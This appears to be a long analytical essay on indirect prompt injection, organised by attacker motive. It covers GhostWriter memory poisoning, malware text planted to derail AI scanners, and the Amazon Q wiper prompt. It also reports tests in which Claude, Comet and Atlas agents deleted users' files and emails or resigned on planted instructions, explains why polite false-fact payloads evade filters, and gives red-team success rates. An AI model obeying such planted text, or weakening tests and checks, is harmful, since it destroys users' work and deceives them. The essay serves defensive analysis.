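Companies have spent decades trying to influence search results, and many now pay for help influencing chatbots' answers, a business often called generative engine optimisation. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* calls it in some ways an evolution of search engine optimisation (SEO), and says that the top answer is probably still a worthwhile option. Some of this work makes answers more accurate. Deccan Herald's *Chatbot marketing* reports that the health software company Athenahealth found that chatbots had no information about some of its products and relied on websites years out of date. Publishing better information would help customers as well as the company.

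An instruction to an AI can be harmless. Google found site owners who asked AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries, and classed this as helpful guidance. On this view, a spa that asks an AI for a good review is only advertising aggressively.

People can recognise an advert and discount it, but a user who receives a tilted recommendation never sees the instruction behind it. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, warns that hidden instructions can influence which suppliers an assistant picks without the buyer's knowledge. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, compares such hidden text to the white-on-white text that websites once used to fool search engines. But a person who followed a manipulated search result could still judge the page, whereas an assistant's user may read only the answer.

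People may also be poor at noticing promotion within an answer. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, studied adverts inserted into a chatbot's replies, and many participants said the AI had affected their decisions. No third-party attacker placed those adverts, but a planted recommendation would look much the same to the user.

However, users don't see most of the ordinary marketing behind an answer either, so invisibility alone can't distinguish attacks from marketing. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides, which some people take in the hope of improving their health, spammed a Reddit forum to influence AI answers. *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (Marketplace, 2026) mentions a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over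 real ones. Misleading content can thus tilt an answer without any instruction to the model. It falls outside the definition of prompt injection but may harm the user just as much.

Research on CVs and papers has the same problem. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) count subtle self-promotion as injection if it is designed to influence the model and adds no new qualifications. Under that definition, many candidates who polish their CVs for a screening system count as attackers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average, though some of the rewrites may simply have been clearer.

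Google's spam policies forbid hiding text from human visitors to manipulate search engines, and they also forbid attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search. They allow properly labeled paid links. PPC Land reports that Google clarified in May 2026 that its existing rules cover AI answers. A site that breaks the rules may drop in the rankings or disappear from the results. The rules apply only to Google Search, so they don't stop a company from planting a recommendation in another firm's assistant.

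Microsoft compares the memory prompts to adware, software that shows unwanted adverts, because both arrive without the user's informed consent. Consent is a more useful test than invisibility. A shopper would probably not mind if a bakery's website included an instruction for assistants to mention that it closes on Mondays, but would object to a hidden instruction to recommend the bakery ahead of better ones, even if its bread were good.

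## Spying for a state

An intelligence service usually wants information from particular people, whereas a company that plants a recommendation wants to reach as many shoppers as it can, and a thief will use any key that opens something valuable. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* describes a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and links to China, which has long denied cyberespionage. In a recent campaign, the group wrote to fewer than ten people, including experts on AI regulation and export controls. Proofpoint inferred that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not just to get technology.

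Secrecy also matters more to a spy than to a thief. A thief who sells a stolen customer list already has the money by the time the company finds out. A government that has read another's negotiating position loses most of its advantage if the other side notices and changes that position. The government can also take its time. TA419 has been trying to steal passwords from people at think tanks, universities and defence contractors since at least 2025.

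Some state groups don't fit this description. North Korean hackers also attack cryptocurrency companies, and a group that wants money can behave much like an ordinary thief.

### What a spy needs from an agent

A spy needs an agent with broad read access, while a thief may be satisfied with one password. Spies often can't tell in advance which document will matter, and they may learn as much from a calendar as from a report. An office assistant that can search someone's mail, files and chats is therefore an attractive target. EchoLeak could expose only material related to one question at a time, but this limit would matter less to a spy than to a thief, because a spy can wait for the target to ask more questions.

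The outbound channel has to be hard to detect. Suppose an agent leaks one document every working day for six months, or about 130 documents. If the victim has a 1% chance of noticing each leak, independently of the others, the operation has a 27% chance of staying secret. If the chance of noticing each leak is 0.1%, the chance of staying secret rises to 88%.

Finally, the spy needs persistence, meaning that the agent keeps working for the spy after it has read the payload. Without persistence, the spy has to send a new payload for each theft, and every new email is another chance for someone to notice.

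### Persistence through memory

An assistant's memory can provide this persistence. The companies that planted recommendations there through "Summarize with AI" buttons needed the user to click. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, New Mexico State University, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that needs only an email or a calendar invitation.

The attack targets assistants that read incoming messages automatically and save what they learn. In one example, the attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed, and the assistant stores the new address. When the user later asks it to email that colleague, it retrieves the false address and sends the message to the attacker. Deleting the attacker's email may not help. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can keep using what it saved after the source is gone.

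The researchers found no ready-made office assistants with long-term memory that suited their test, so they adapted five existing memory systems. They gave each one simulated email and calendar tools and the memories of an invented working week. They ran 16 attack scenarios five times each, using four fairly small models, one from each of OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google (Gemini) and Meta (Llama).

On average, the agents stored about 98% of the payloads and acted on about 60%. The storage rate is high because these systems save most of what they receive. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, the two that rewrite information before saving it, lost any payloads.

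The 60% appears to count only cases in which the agent had retrieved the planted memory. Retrieval averaged about 94% with the OpenAI and DeepSeek models but fell as low as 57% elsewhere. Multiplying the three rates gives a rough overall success rate of 55% when retrieval is 94%, and 34% when it is 57%. However, the researchers tried only one user request per planted memory. In a real attack the memory would stay in place, so a spy's payload that failed on one request might succeed on a later one.

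Of the memory systems tested, ExpeL was the least vulnerable, with activation rates of 28% to 63%, because it treats memories as examples of past work rather than established facts. But it followed a standard prompt injection from a public benchmark 92% of the time, while the same injection almost always failed against most of the other systems.

The most useful finding for a spy is that false facts and polite requests can be harder to detect than commands. The researchers wrote payloads in both styles. A model trained to filter out prompt injections caught none of them, while a ChatGPT model asked to look for injections caught 85% of the commands but only 6% of the gentler versions. An email giving a false new address for a colleague looks like ordinary office correspondence, and the only way to expose it may be to ask the colleague.

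Such an email is more convincing if it mentions real people and projects. Torres and colleagues assume that insiders and business partners know these details, while outsiders rely on public information. A state can narrow that gap with research. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers who asked AI models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies.

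Some of the tested payloads would be too conspicuous for a careful spy. One told the agent to CC an outside address on all correspondence with a client, but every recipient could see that address.

The researchers also built a defence that checks information before the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. With the strictest settings, the attacks' success rate fell below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama, and the agents stayed almost as useful. But the simulated attackers didn't know about the defence, whereas a state could spend months practising against a copy. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more freely makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison.

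### Hacking with AI and hacking someone else's AI

News reports about state hackers and AI mostly describe hackers who use AI as a tool. For example, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that used Gemini to design an automated system for probing networks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an Iranian group used generative AI to research targets and write deceptive messages in the targets' languages. In both cases the hackers were the AI's users, so these were not third-party prompt injections.

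Google's May report describes a group that told Gemini to act as a security expert so that it would help find flaws in routers. The report calls this a simple form of prompt injection, but it is not indirect prompt injection, because the group itself was using the model it deceived.

### What Google has seen

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and helps investigate break-ins, reported on AI threats four times in 2026. According to Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), by February it had seen no direct attacks on leading models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, a term mainly used for state-backed hackers. It had, however, seen private companies trying to copy models by collecting their answers.

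The May report found that attackers were targeting add-ons and connectors, and had not broken the core security of leading models. The only group it named in that part, TeamPCP, is a criminal group.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that by September, state espionage groups were among those increasingly targeting proprietary AI research and models. This goes beyond the February finding, but attackers can steal an AI company's research without injecting anyone's agent. The September findings did include malicious prompts and package descriptions written to trick AI assistants, which ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* attributes to TeamPCP again.

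The November report contains the closest case so far. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes attacks on cryptocurrency organisations by MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group. Its members posed as recruiters and persuaded people to run "diagnostic" scripts. Once inside, they edited settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that starting the program would download a backdoor, software that lets an intruder back in.

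This made the victim's agent a means of persistence, but it was not prompt injection, because the settings made the program fetch the backdoor at launch and no model had to read a payload and comply. The group also needed access to the victim's code before it could change anything.

### GuardBreaker and Gaslight

State-aligned groups have planted text for other people's AI tools to read in at least two cases, both involving malware. In August 2026, the security company ESET reported on a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine to install a program for delivering further malware. The script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon, written as a comment so that it had no effect when the script ran. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET named the technique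 GuardBreaker.

UAC-0099 has previously passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* describes an earlier use of the technique, with text about nuclear and biological weapons. Defenders can easily counter it by treating a refusal as a reason to inspect the file more closely. ESET recommends further checks whenever an AI tool produces no result.

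SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* analyses Mac spyware that the researchers link to North Korea with high confidence. The spyware contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired access, full disks and failed operations. They imitate the format an AI analysis tool might use for its own messages, to make the tool treat the problems as real and stop its analysis.

Gaslight can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the Mac's password store, and send them out through the messaging service Telegram. It does all of this with conventional malware code, and the planted text is there only to keep analysts from finding out. GuardBreaker also helped conceal an attack. Neither group used a victim's agent to steal anything.

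In both cases, researchers found a planted instruction but no evidence that a tool obeyed it. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) nevertheless presents the fake messages as causing tools to abandon their analysis, enabling data theft. SentinelLABS describes only what the messages were designed to do. It notes that the conventional scanners on VirusTotal had missed the file, but those scanners would have had no reason to follow the messages.

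### Why there are no known cases of theft

One explanation is that states have easier methods. TA419 impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House official, and tried to lead targets to password-stealing websites. A stolen password can open a whole mailbox, and using it doesn't depend on a model complying. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still exploit known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale.

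The UAC-0099 case supports this explanation. The group evidently knew that text in a file can influence an AI model, but used that knowledge only to protect an ordinary malware attack.

The easier methods can fail, though, if the target gets suspicious. Alex Engler, one of TA419's targets, thought the invitation felt slightly off, checked with others in the field and realised it was fake. A payload for an assistant that reads mail automatically doesn't have to fool the recipient.

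The other explanation is that states have succeeded without anyone noticing. An injected agent may leave no malware on the victim's computer, and in an attack like ShadowLeak the stolen data is sent from the AI company's servers. Scans of the public web don't reach private email, where an injection can look like a polite note about a colleague's new address. GuardBreaker and Gaslight became public because security companies collect and dissect malware, but nobody routinely collects emails like these.

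Email companies can find some payloads. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate people and AI assistants. But these emails contained hidden instructions, which are easier to search for than a visible false statement.

The lack of known cases is still some evidence against state use. Suppose each state campaign of this kind had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none had come to light would be 60% if there had been 10 campaigns, but only 8% if there had been 50. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the public record is better evidence against widespread use than against a few careful operations. For most state groups, the more likely explanation for the lack of cases is that they use easier methods, since researchers keep catching them doing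 so.

Several kinds of evidence could help settle the matter:

| Evidence | If states prefer easier methods | If states inject agents unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mailboxes and assistant memories of known espionage targets | Phishing emails but hardly any payloads | Payloads, including old ones still in memory |
| Decoy mailboxes that belong to invented experts and have AI assistants | Attempts to steal passwords | Messages written for the assistant |
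| Servers that state hackers leave exposed | Malware and password-stealing pages | Payloads for named people, and data their agents sent back |
| Leaks with no sign of malware or a stolen password | No more common among people who use agents | More common among people whose agents read their mail |

Hackers sometimes leave their servers exposed. Google found one in 2026 that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, and another that held an automated system for writing and launching attacks. An exposed server belonging to an espionage group could provide the clearest evidence of this kind of spying, because it might contain both the payloads and the stolen documents.

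Mail providers and AI companies are best placed to search mailboxes and assistants' memories, with their customers' permission. They would have to look for more than suspicious commands. To look for an attack like GhostWriter, for example, they could list every contact address that an assistant had changed because of an incoming email, and ask the contacts whether they had really changed address.

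## Sabotage and pranks

Some attackers only want an agent to fail, misbehave or go away. They include vandals, protesters, rivals, jokers and site owners trying to stop scrapers. Unlike spies, thieves and scammers, they aren't trying to get anything out of the agent, so they don't need a way to send data out or collect money. Many of them do want people to notice what they did.

### Why the payloads look alike

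A thief's payload has to include a destination for the stolen data or money, which investigators can sometimes trace. Attackers who want nothing back can leave this out. They usually just order the agent to drop its task and do something useless or harmful, and a protester and a joker may word that order identically.

Injected instructions to produce useless output are far more common than harmful ones. Khodayari and colleagues counted 8,469 payloads, on 1,840 hosts, meant to make a model produce garbage. They found only 157 payloads, on 24 hosts, that contained computer commands, such as one to delete a database table. The most common garbage template, which appears 3,504 times, is a request for random numbers. Others are requests for a story or an editorial on an arbitrary topic.

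Two site owners have publicly explained why they planted such text. Eric Bailey's *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* presents the "cabbage" payload on his blog as a protest against AI companies that copied his writing without permission. He thinks that scrapers ignore robots.txt, the file where a site states what automated visitors may read, and that the work of blocking their addresses would never end. He therefore wanted to make copying his site expensive, and ideally to crash the model. Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well* adopts his idea with a hidden request for a sea shanty, and compares the result to "throwing paint on a fur coat".

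Palo Alto Networks rate requests like Bailey's as low severity, a level they describe as playful, protective or non-malicious. But they also list his page beside scam sites in their indicators of compromise, a type of list security teams use to block addresses.

There is less evidence of sabotage by business rivals. Sewani suggests that text designed to make a model refuse to answer could hinder competitors' automated research, but none of his ten examples is clearly the work of one business trying to hurt another.

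### From flan to file deletion

The mildest payloads spoil an answer. Google found invisible text with an instruction for agents to change their conversational tone. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* says the text was in a transparent font. Palo Alto Networks mentions requests to include a flan recipe. Sewani found a hidden paragraph with instructions to credit the site's owner, suggest hiring him, and scatter the word "cows" through the summary. Another payload contains a false statement that the copyright owner has forbidden any answer, with a poem about corn as the alternative.

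Other injections are meant to waste the agent's resources. In his post, Bailey asks for 100,000 repetitions of "cabbage". The number is five million in the version that Palo Alto Networks found on his site. If the word takes up two tokens and output costs $10 per million tokens, five million repetitions would cost the agent's operator $100 each time the model complied in full. If the developer limited answers to 8,000 tokens, the cost would be 8 cents.

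Limiting answer length does not help against the endless page that Google found, because the agent wastes its time reading the page. The agent needs a limit on how much it downloads or how long it waits.

Some payloads are traps to expose automated visitors. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 of these "honeypots" on 18 hosts. They typically include an instruction to contact an outside address, so the site's owner learns that an AI has read the page.

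Site owners can't choose whom these traps affect. Bailey hid his text from screen readers as well as from sight so that blind visitors would not have to listen to it, but an assistant that summarises the page for one of them may still receive it.

Many traps also rarely work. On about 80% of the affected hosts, the payload was in the HTTP headers, which the model doesn't receive if a program passes it only the page's text. When Khodayari and colleagues included the headers, the compliance rate was 0.2%, partly because the long inputs overwhelmed some models.

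The destructive payloads are crude, though they could do serious damage. One page that Palo Alto Networks found combines a command to wipe the file system with a "fork bomb", a tiny program that starts copies of itself until the computer stops responding. Sewani found another page with a plainly visible command to delete a folder whose name suggests that it holds backups. Google found a simple deletion command that it thought was unlikely to succeed.

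### Why a joke can cost more than a theft

Data theft usually leaves the original in place, so a company whose customer list is copied can keep serving its customers. The company may be unable to do so if an agent deletes the only copy of the list.

A thief also has reasons to limit the damage. The scammers behind the fake Python library charged $3, probably to avoid attention. A joker who plants a deletion command gains nothing from holding back and may never have thought about who would read it. Suppose a designer's agent obeys the command and deletes the only copy of three weeks' work. At $400 a day for 15 working days, the loss is $6,000, or 2,000 times the fake licence fee.

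An attacker also needs fewer conditions to cause deletion than the three Willison lists for data theft. The agent only has to read untrusted content and have permission to delete, which assistants that tidy mailboxes and folders have by design.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which a planted email, supposedly from the user's employer, said that messages had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and that no confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic later added defences that stopped this attack. Across 123 test cases covering various kinds of attack, the success rate was 23.6% before the new defences and 11.2% afterwards.

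Anthropic has since reported an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a test that combines known effective techniques. This test differs from the one that gave the earlier 11.2% rate, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the difference in tests is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

A user's instructions can make an agent more vulnerable to sabotage. In *From Inbox to Wipeout*, Rousseau (2025) tested Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. The user asked it to check the inbox and complete any recent organisation tasks. A planted email, written as a friendly note from a colleague, contained numbered steps to organise the shared drive, delete loose files and check that everything looked tidy. Comet deleted real files without asking for confirmation.

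The user had told the agent to take tasks from emails, so it could not simply ignore every instruction in them. To protect the user, it would have had to judge whether this sender was allowed to assign this task. Rousseau believes the polite tone and orderly steps made the agent less likely to object, but gives no success rates for polite and blunt versions. Rousseau works for Straiker, which sells protection for AI agents. The files went to Google Drive's trash, so the user could still have recovered them.

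### The Amazon Q incident

In July 2025, a prompt for wiping computers reached the public release of a coding assistant. Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and programmers can add it to the code editor Visual Studio Code as an extension. AWS's bulletins and a reconstruction from GitHub records, Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, show how it got there:

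1. The intruder stole an access token. AWS (2025) explains that its build service could automatically run code from a stranger's pull request, and that such code could read the token out of the build machine's memory.
2. The token allowed more than it should have, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). It let the intruder change the extension's code directly. On 13 July, an account called lkmanka58 saved a file containing the prompt.
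3. Twenty minutes later, the same account changed the script that packages the extension. The script would now fetch the file and build it into the product, but only for a public release, so ordinary tests would not reveal it.
4. On 17 July, Amazon released version 1.84.0 with the intruder's code inside.

The prompt's stated goal was to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete the user's files and cloud resources. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) adds that it included an instruction to keep running until the job was complete. The intruder's code would have started Q in a non-interactive mode with all its tools approved in advance, so Q would not have asked the user to confirm anything. A programmer logged in to AWS could have lost databases and servers as well as the files on a laptop.

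AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from running. Amazon removed the code, released a clean version about 31 hours after the bad one, and told SC Media that no customer resources had been affected. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension, but that count covers every version since its launch. Fewer people must have received 1.84.0, which was available only briefly.

In *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the intruder told 404 Media that the purpose was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". According to SC Media's summary of the interview, the intruder deliberately made the wiper defective as a warning, to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. A deliberate syntax error would fit both the intruder's account and AWS's, but AWS does not say whether the error was deliberate.

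Anger is another possible motive. Hours before planting the prompt, lkmanka58 posted a complaint calling Q deceptive and "a donkey with a keyboard". The intruder also claimed they could have done much more damage with the access. This is believable, because someone who can change an extension's code can include ordinary deletion commands, which work whether or not a model complies. Using a prompt instead makes more sense for someone who wanted to embarrass an AI product.

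Amazon withdrew the code on 18 July but did not publish its bulletin until the evening of 23 July, hours after 404 Media's story. McLaughlin concluded in The Information that AWS had failed the intruder's test.

The prompt arrived as part of the software, not in content that Q read while working, so this was not indirect prompt injection. But AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges injection flaws in Q and another AWS coding tool. They involved a malicious file that the agent opened with ordinary commands it could run without approval. An attacker would not have needed a stolen token to exploit them.

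A good purpose does not make such a test acceptable. The Connecticut litigant who hid instructions in a court filing later called it an "audit" of whether the court used AI, according to Search Engine Journal, but the judge still sanctioned him. An intruder who plants a deliberately disabled wiper could also delete strangers' files if the safety mechanism contains a mistake.

### Quiet sabotage

An attacker can also corrupt the user's work without deleting it. The agent might lower one figure in a spreadsheet, drop a "not" from a contract summary, or weaken a test that a program has to pass.

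Suppose a programmer asks an agent to update a shop's payment software. The project has a test that fails if a bill is off by even a cent. The agent reads a web page with a false notice that differences of up to 1% are now acceptable, and changes the test to match. Later, someone introduces an error that overcharges every customer by 0.8%. The test still passes. If the shop has $2 million in annual sales, it overcharges its customers by $16,000 a year until one of them notices.

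The closest experiments to this involve code. SC Media describes a 2025 demonstration by the company Pillar Security against two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Pillar Security hid instructions in a rules file, which tells an assistant how to work on a project, and showed that these instructions could lead the assistant to add security holes to the project's code.

In March 2026, researchers at the internet company Cloudflare found scripts containing text meant to manipulate the company's AI detection systems. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes how they then inserted varying amounts of such text to measure its effect on models' ability to classify scripts. A planted instruction that changes a model's classification could leave a security team with a report that malicious code is safe. The nearest equivalent in office work is GhostWriter, in which a false email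 address ended up in an assistant's memory, though this redirected messages rather than altering documents.

| | Deletion | Quiet sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Often within hours, when someone looks for the missing file | Possibly months later, or never |
| Recovery | Restore the last good copy | Find out when the error began, then correct it and every decision based on it |
| Who would want it | Vandals, protesters and careless jokers | Rivals, people with a grudge, hostile states, and site owners who want to spoil scraped data |

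Altered data can be harder to recover than deleted data because the change may go unnoticed for longer. For example, a company might back up its files every night and keep each copy for 30 days. If an agent deletes a price list on Monday and someone notices on Tuesday, the company loses at most a day's changes. But if the agent alters one price and nobody notices for ten weeks, every remaining backup contains the wrong price, and the company may have signed contracts based on it.

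Review gives only partial protection. If three people read a report and each independently has a 20% chance of noticing the changed figure, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will notice it.

Most pranksters want people to see the errors they cause, but a rival might want a competitor to lose a contract through what looks like bad arithmetic. Site owners sometimes have a similar aim. Bailey thought that scattering random gibberish or falsehoods around his site would work better than cabbage, though he feared breaking something. Frontend Focus' *Poisoning Well* links to a nonsense version of the article, meant for crawlers that ignore a request not to follow the link. Nonsense without an instruction is not prompt injection, but this method is more selective than a hidden command because crawlers that respect the site's rules never see the nonsense.

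Neither the Pillar Security demonstration nor Cloudflare's experiment identified a victim whose work had been quietly corrupted. A successful attack of this kind would look like an ordinary mistake by the model or its user, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

### Agents that speak in public

One of the first uses of prompt injection was to embarrass a bot's owner in public. In September 2022, Twitter users discovered they could take over a bot belonging to remoteli.io, a website about remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to reply to posts about remote work. People wrote posts telling it to ignore its instructions, and got it to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The claim was absurd, so it embarrassed the bot's owner but hurt nobody else.

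The theft from Grok's wallet in May 2026 also began with a stranger's post to a chatbot that replies in public, but it did far more harm because Bankr's bot had permission to move money.

Agents can also embarrass their users in private. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how OpenAI uses an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in its browser agent. CyberScoop describes one demonstration in which the attacker planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user asked for help with an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf. The user could probably retract the resignation with a phone call, unless the boss wanted to accept it.

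A prank causes serious harm, not just embarrassment, when people believe a false statement and act on it before anyone corrects it, so a plausible lie is more dangerous than an outrageous one. If a local newspaper's agent posts that a named doctor is under investigation for fraud, patients may leave the practice that afternoon. The doctor never used the agent and had no way to prevent the post, though they may have a defamation claim.

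False official statements can cost people money or put them in danger. An attacker could make a water company's agent tell residents that contaminated water is safe to drink. The organisation may also be liable for what its agent says. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The case did not involve prompt injection. An organisation that could prove an attack might have a better defence, but the false advice would harm the customer just as much.

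Financial markets can react to a false post before anyone corrects it. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped sharply and recovered within minutes. No AI was involved, but a payload could have the same effect if it reached an agent with permission to post from such an account. Readers could not tell from the post whether the attacker was playing a prank or had bet on prices falling.

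### Turning damage into a nuisance

Ordinary precautions can limit the harm even if the model obeys. Four of them help with different kinds of sabotage:

| Precaution | The agent deletes files | The agent changes one figure | The agent posts a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backups the agent can't alter | The user loses only recent work | Useful only if someone notices while a good copy remains | No help |
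| A sandbox with copies of the files | The user loses the copies | The error spreads if the user accepts the result | Prevents it if the sandbox can't reach the account |
| Version history | The user restores the files | Shows the change to anyone who looks | May show the cause, but can't undo the effect on readers |
| Review before the action | Stops an obvious mass deletion | Works only if the reviewer checks that figure | Stops it if the reviewer spots the error |

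These protections fail if the agent can switch them off. The command that Sewani found appears to target backups, and a coding agent with enough access can erase a project's version history along with its files. A sandbox on a laptop would not have contained the Amazon Q prompt if the user's cloud credentials had been available inside it.

Developers can avoid constant approval requests by reserving them for actions that are hard to reverse. Rousseau recommends requiring confirmation before an agent deletes files in bulk or empties the trash. The agent could still move a single file to the trash without asking, since the user can restore it.

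Publishing is harder to reverse, because readers may copy a post before its owner deletes it. Claude's browser extension normally asks the user before it publishes anything. A company whose agent answers hundreds of people a day could not review every reply, but it could let the agent answer routine questions and require approval for any post that names a person, announces a policy or mentions the company's finances.

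## Which motives favour mass campaigns and which favour chosen targets

In a mass campaign, a prankster can leave a payload on a public page for any agent that reads it, while in a targeted campaign, a spy may write one for a single official's assistant. The choice depends mostly on how much each success is worth to the attacker and how much work it takes.

### The attacker's calculation

An attacker can estimate the return from a campaign like this:

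**expected gain = agents reached × chance of success per agent × gain per success − cost**

The earlier formula for victims' losses is similar, but an attacker also has costs and often gains less than the victim loses.

The table compares two invented cases. The mass campaign reuses the earlier example of a payload that succeeds with 20 agents out of 100,000.

| | Mass payload | Tailored attack |
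| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents reached | 100,000 | 1 |
| Chance of success per agent | 0.02% | 30% |
| Gain per success | $200 | $50,000 |
| Cost | $500 | $5,000 |
| Expected gain | $3,500 | $10,000 |

The tailored attack looks better, but fairly small changes would reverse the ranking. The mass payload does better if the tailored attack's chance of success is below 17%, if the prize is less than about $28,300, or if the preparation costs more than $11,500. The mass payload also does better if it succeeds with 53 agents instead of 20, which would take about 265,000 readings.

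The thief's budget also matters, because the tailored attack fails 70% of the time and the thief then loses the whole $5,000. For the same money, the thief could place ten mass payloads and expect $35,000 if each reached different agents.

Suppose models become ten times harder to fool. The mass payload then succeeds twice, for a net loss of $100. The tailored attack has a 3% chance of success and loses $3,500 on average, so the thief would need a prize of about $167,000 to break even. Better models may therefore push targeted attackers towards richer victims.

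### Why targeted attackers need unusual victims

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010), written long before AI agents existed, divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Sending spam to twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, whereas researching twice as many people takes twice the work. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same money would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of only 386 targets.

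Personalising an attack makes it more likely to succeed. In a phishing experiment that Herley cites, generic emails fooled 16% of people and personalised ones fooled 72%. But a success rate 4.5 times higher doesn't make up for reaching 100,000 times fewer people, so a targeted attacker has to choose victims who are worth far more than average. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

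Worthwhile targets are harder to identify when the victim is an agent's user, because a company's size is public but its agents' permissions usually aren't. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* shows that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to be profitable, the attacker must find a sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. Such signs are easier to find on GitHub, where projects often publish their agents' configuration, and some of the attackers there had clearly read it.

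### What tailoring buys

An attacker who picks one target can find out which tools its agent uses and tailor a payload to them. The attacker can also imitate a document that the target expects. An agent that pays invoices has little basis for flagging an invoice that names a real supplier and order. The attacker can also send another message if the first fails, or practise on a similar agent beforehand.

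Someone who leaves a payload on a web page usually has none of these advantages. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed such payloads less than 4% of the time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that gave attackers far better conditions. The security firm Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies. In each of the 41 simulated scenarios, participants could see the conversation so far, some of the agent's tools and the exact action they had to trigger, and they could retry as often as they liked. In one scenario, they had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, they also had to make the agent hide what had happened in its final reply.

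The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates include every failed draft, and a targeted attacker needs only one draft that works, so they can understate the threat even where they look no worse than the rates for web payloads. Participants eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas.

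An attack that has worked once is much more likely to work than an untested one. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who can practise may therefore turn a 0.5% chance of success into one of around 50%, as long as the victim's agent closely resembles the practice copy.

An attack that works in testing often won't work in real use. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the tools. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models.

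Some attacks also needed little tailoring. One template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models with small changes. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Someone who develops a payload against one difficult target could therefore reuse it in a mass campaign.

### How far persistence goes

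Some developers now publish success rates for repeated attempts. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. For rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the rate went as high as 92%.

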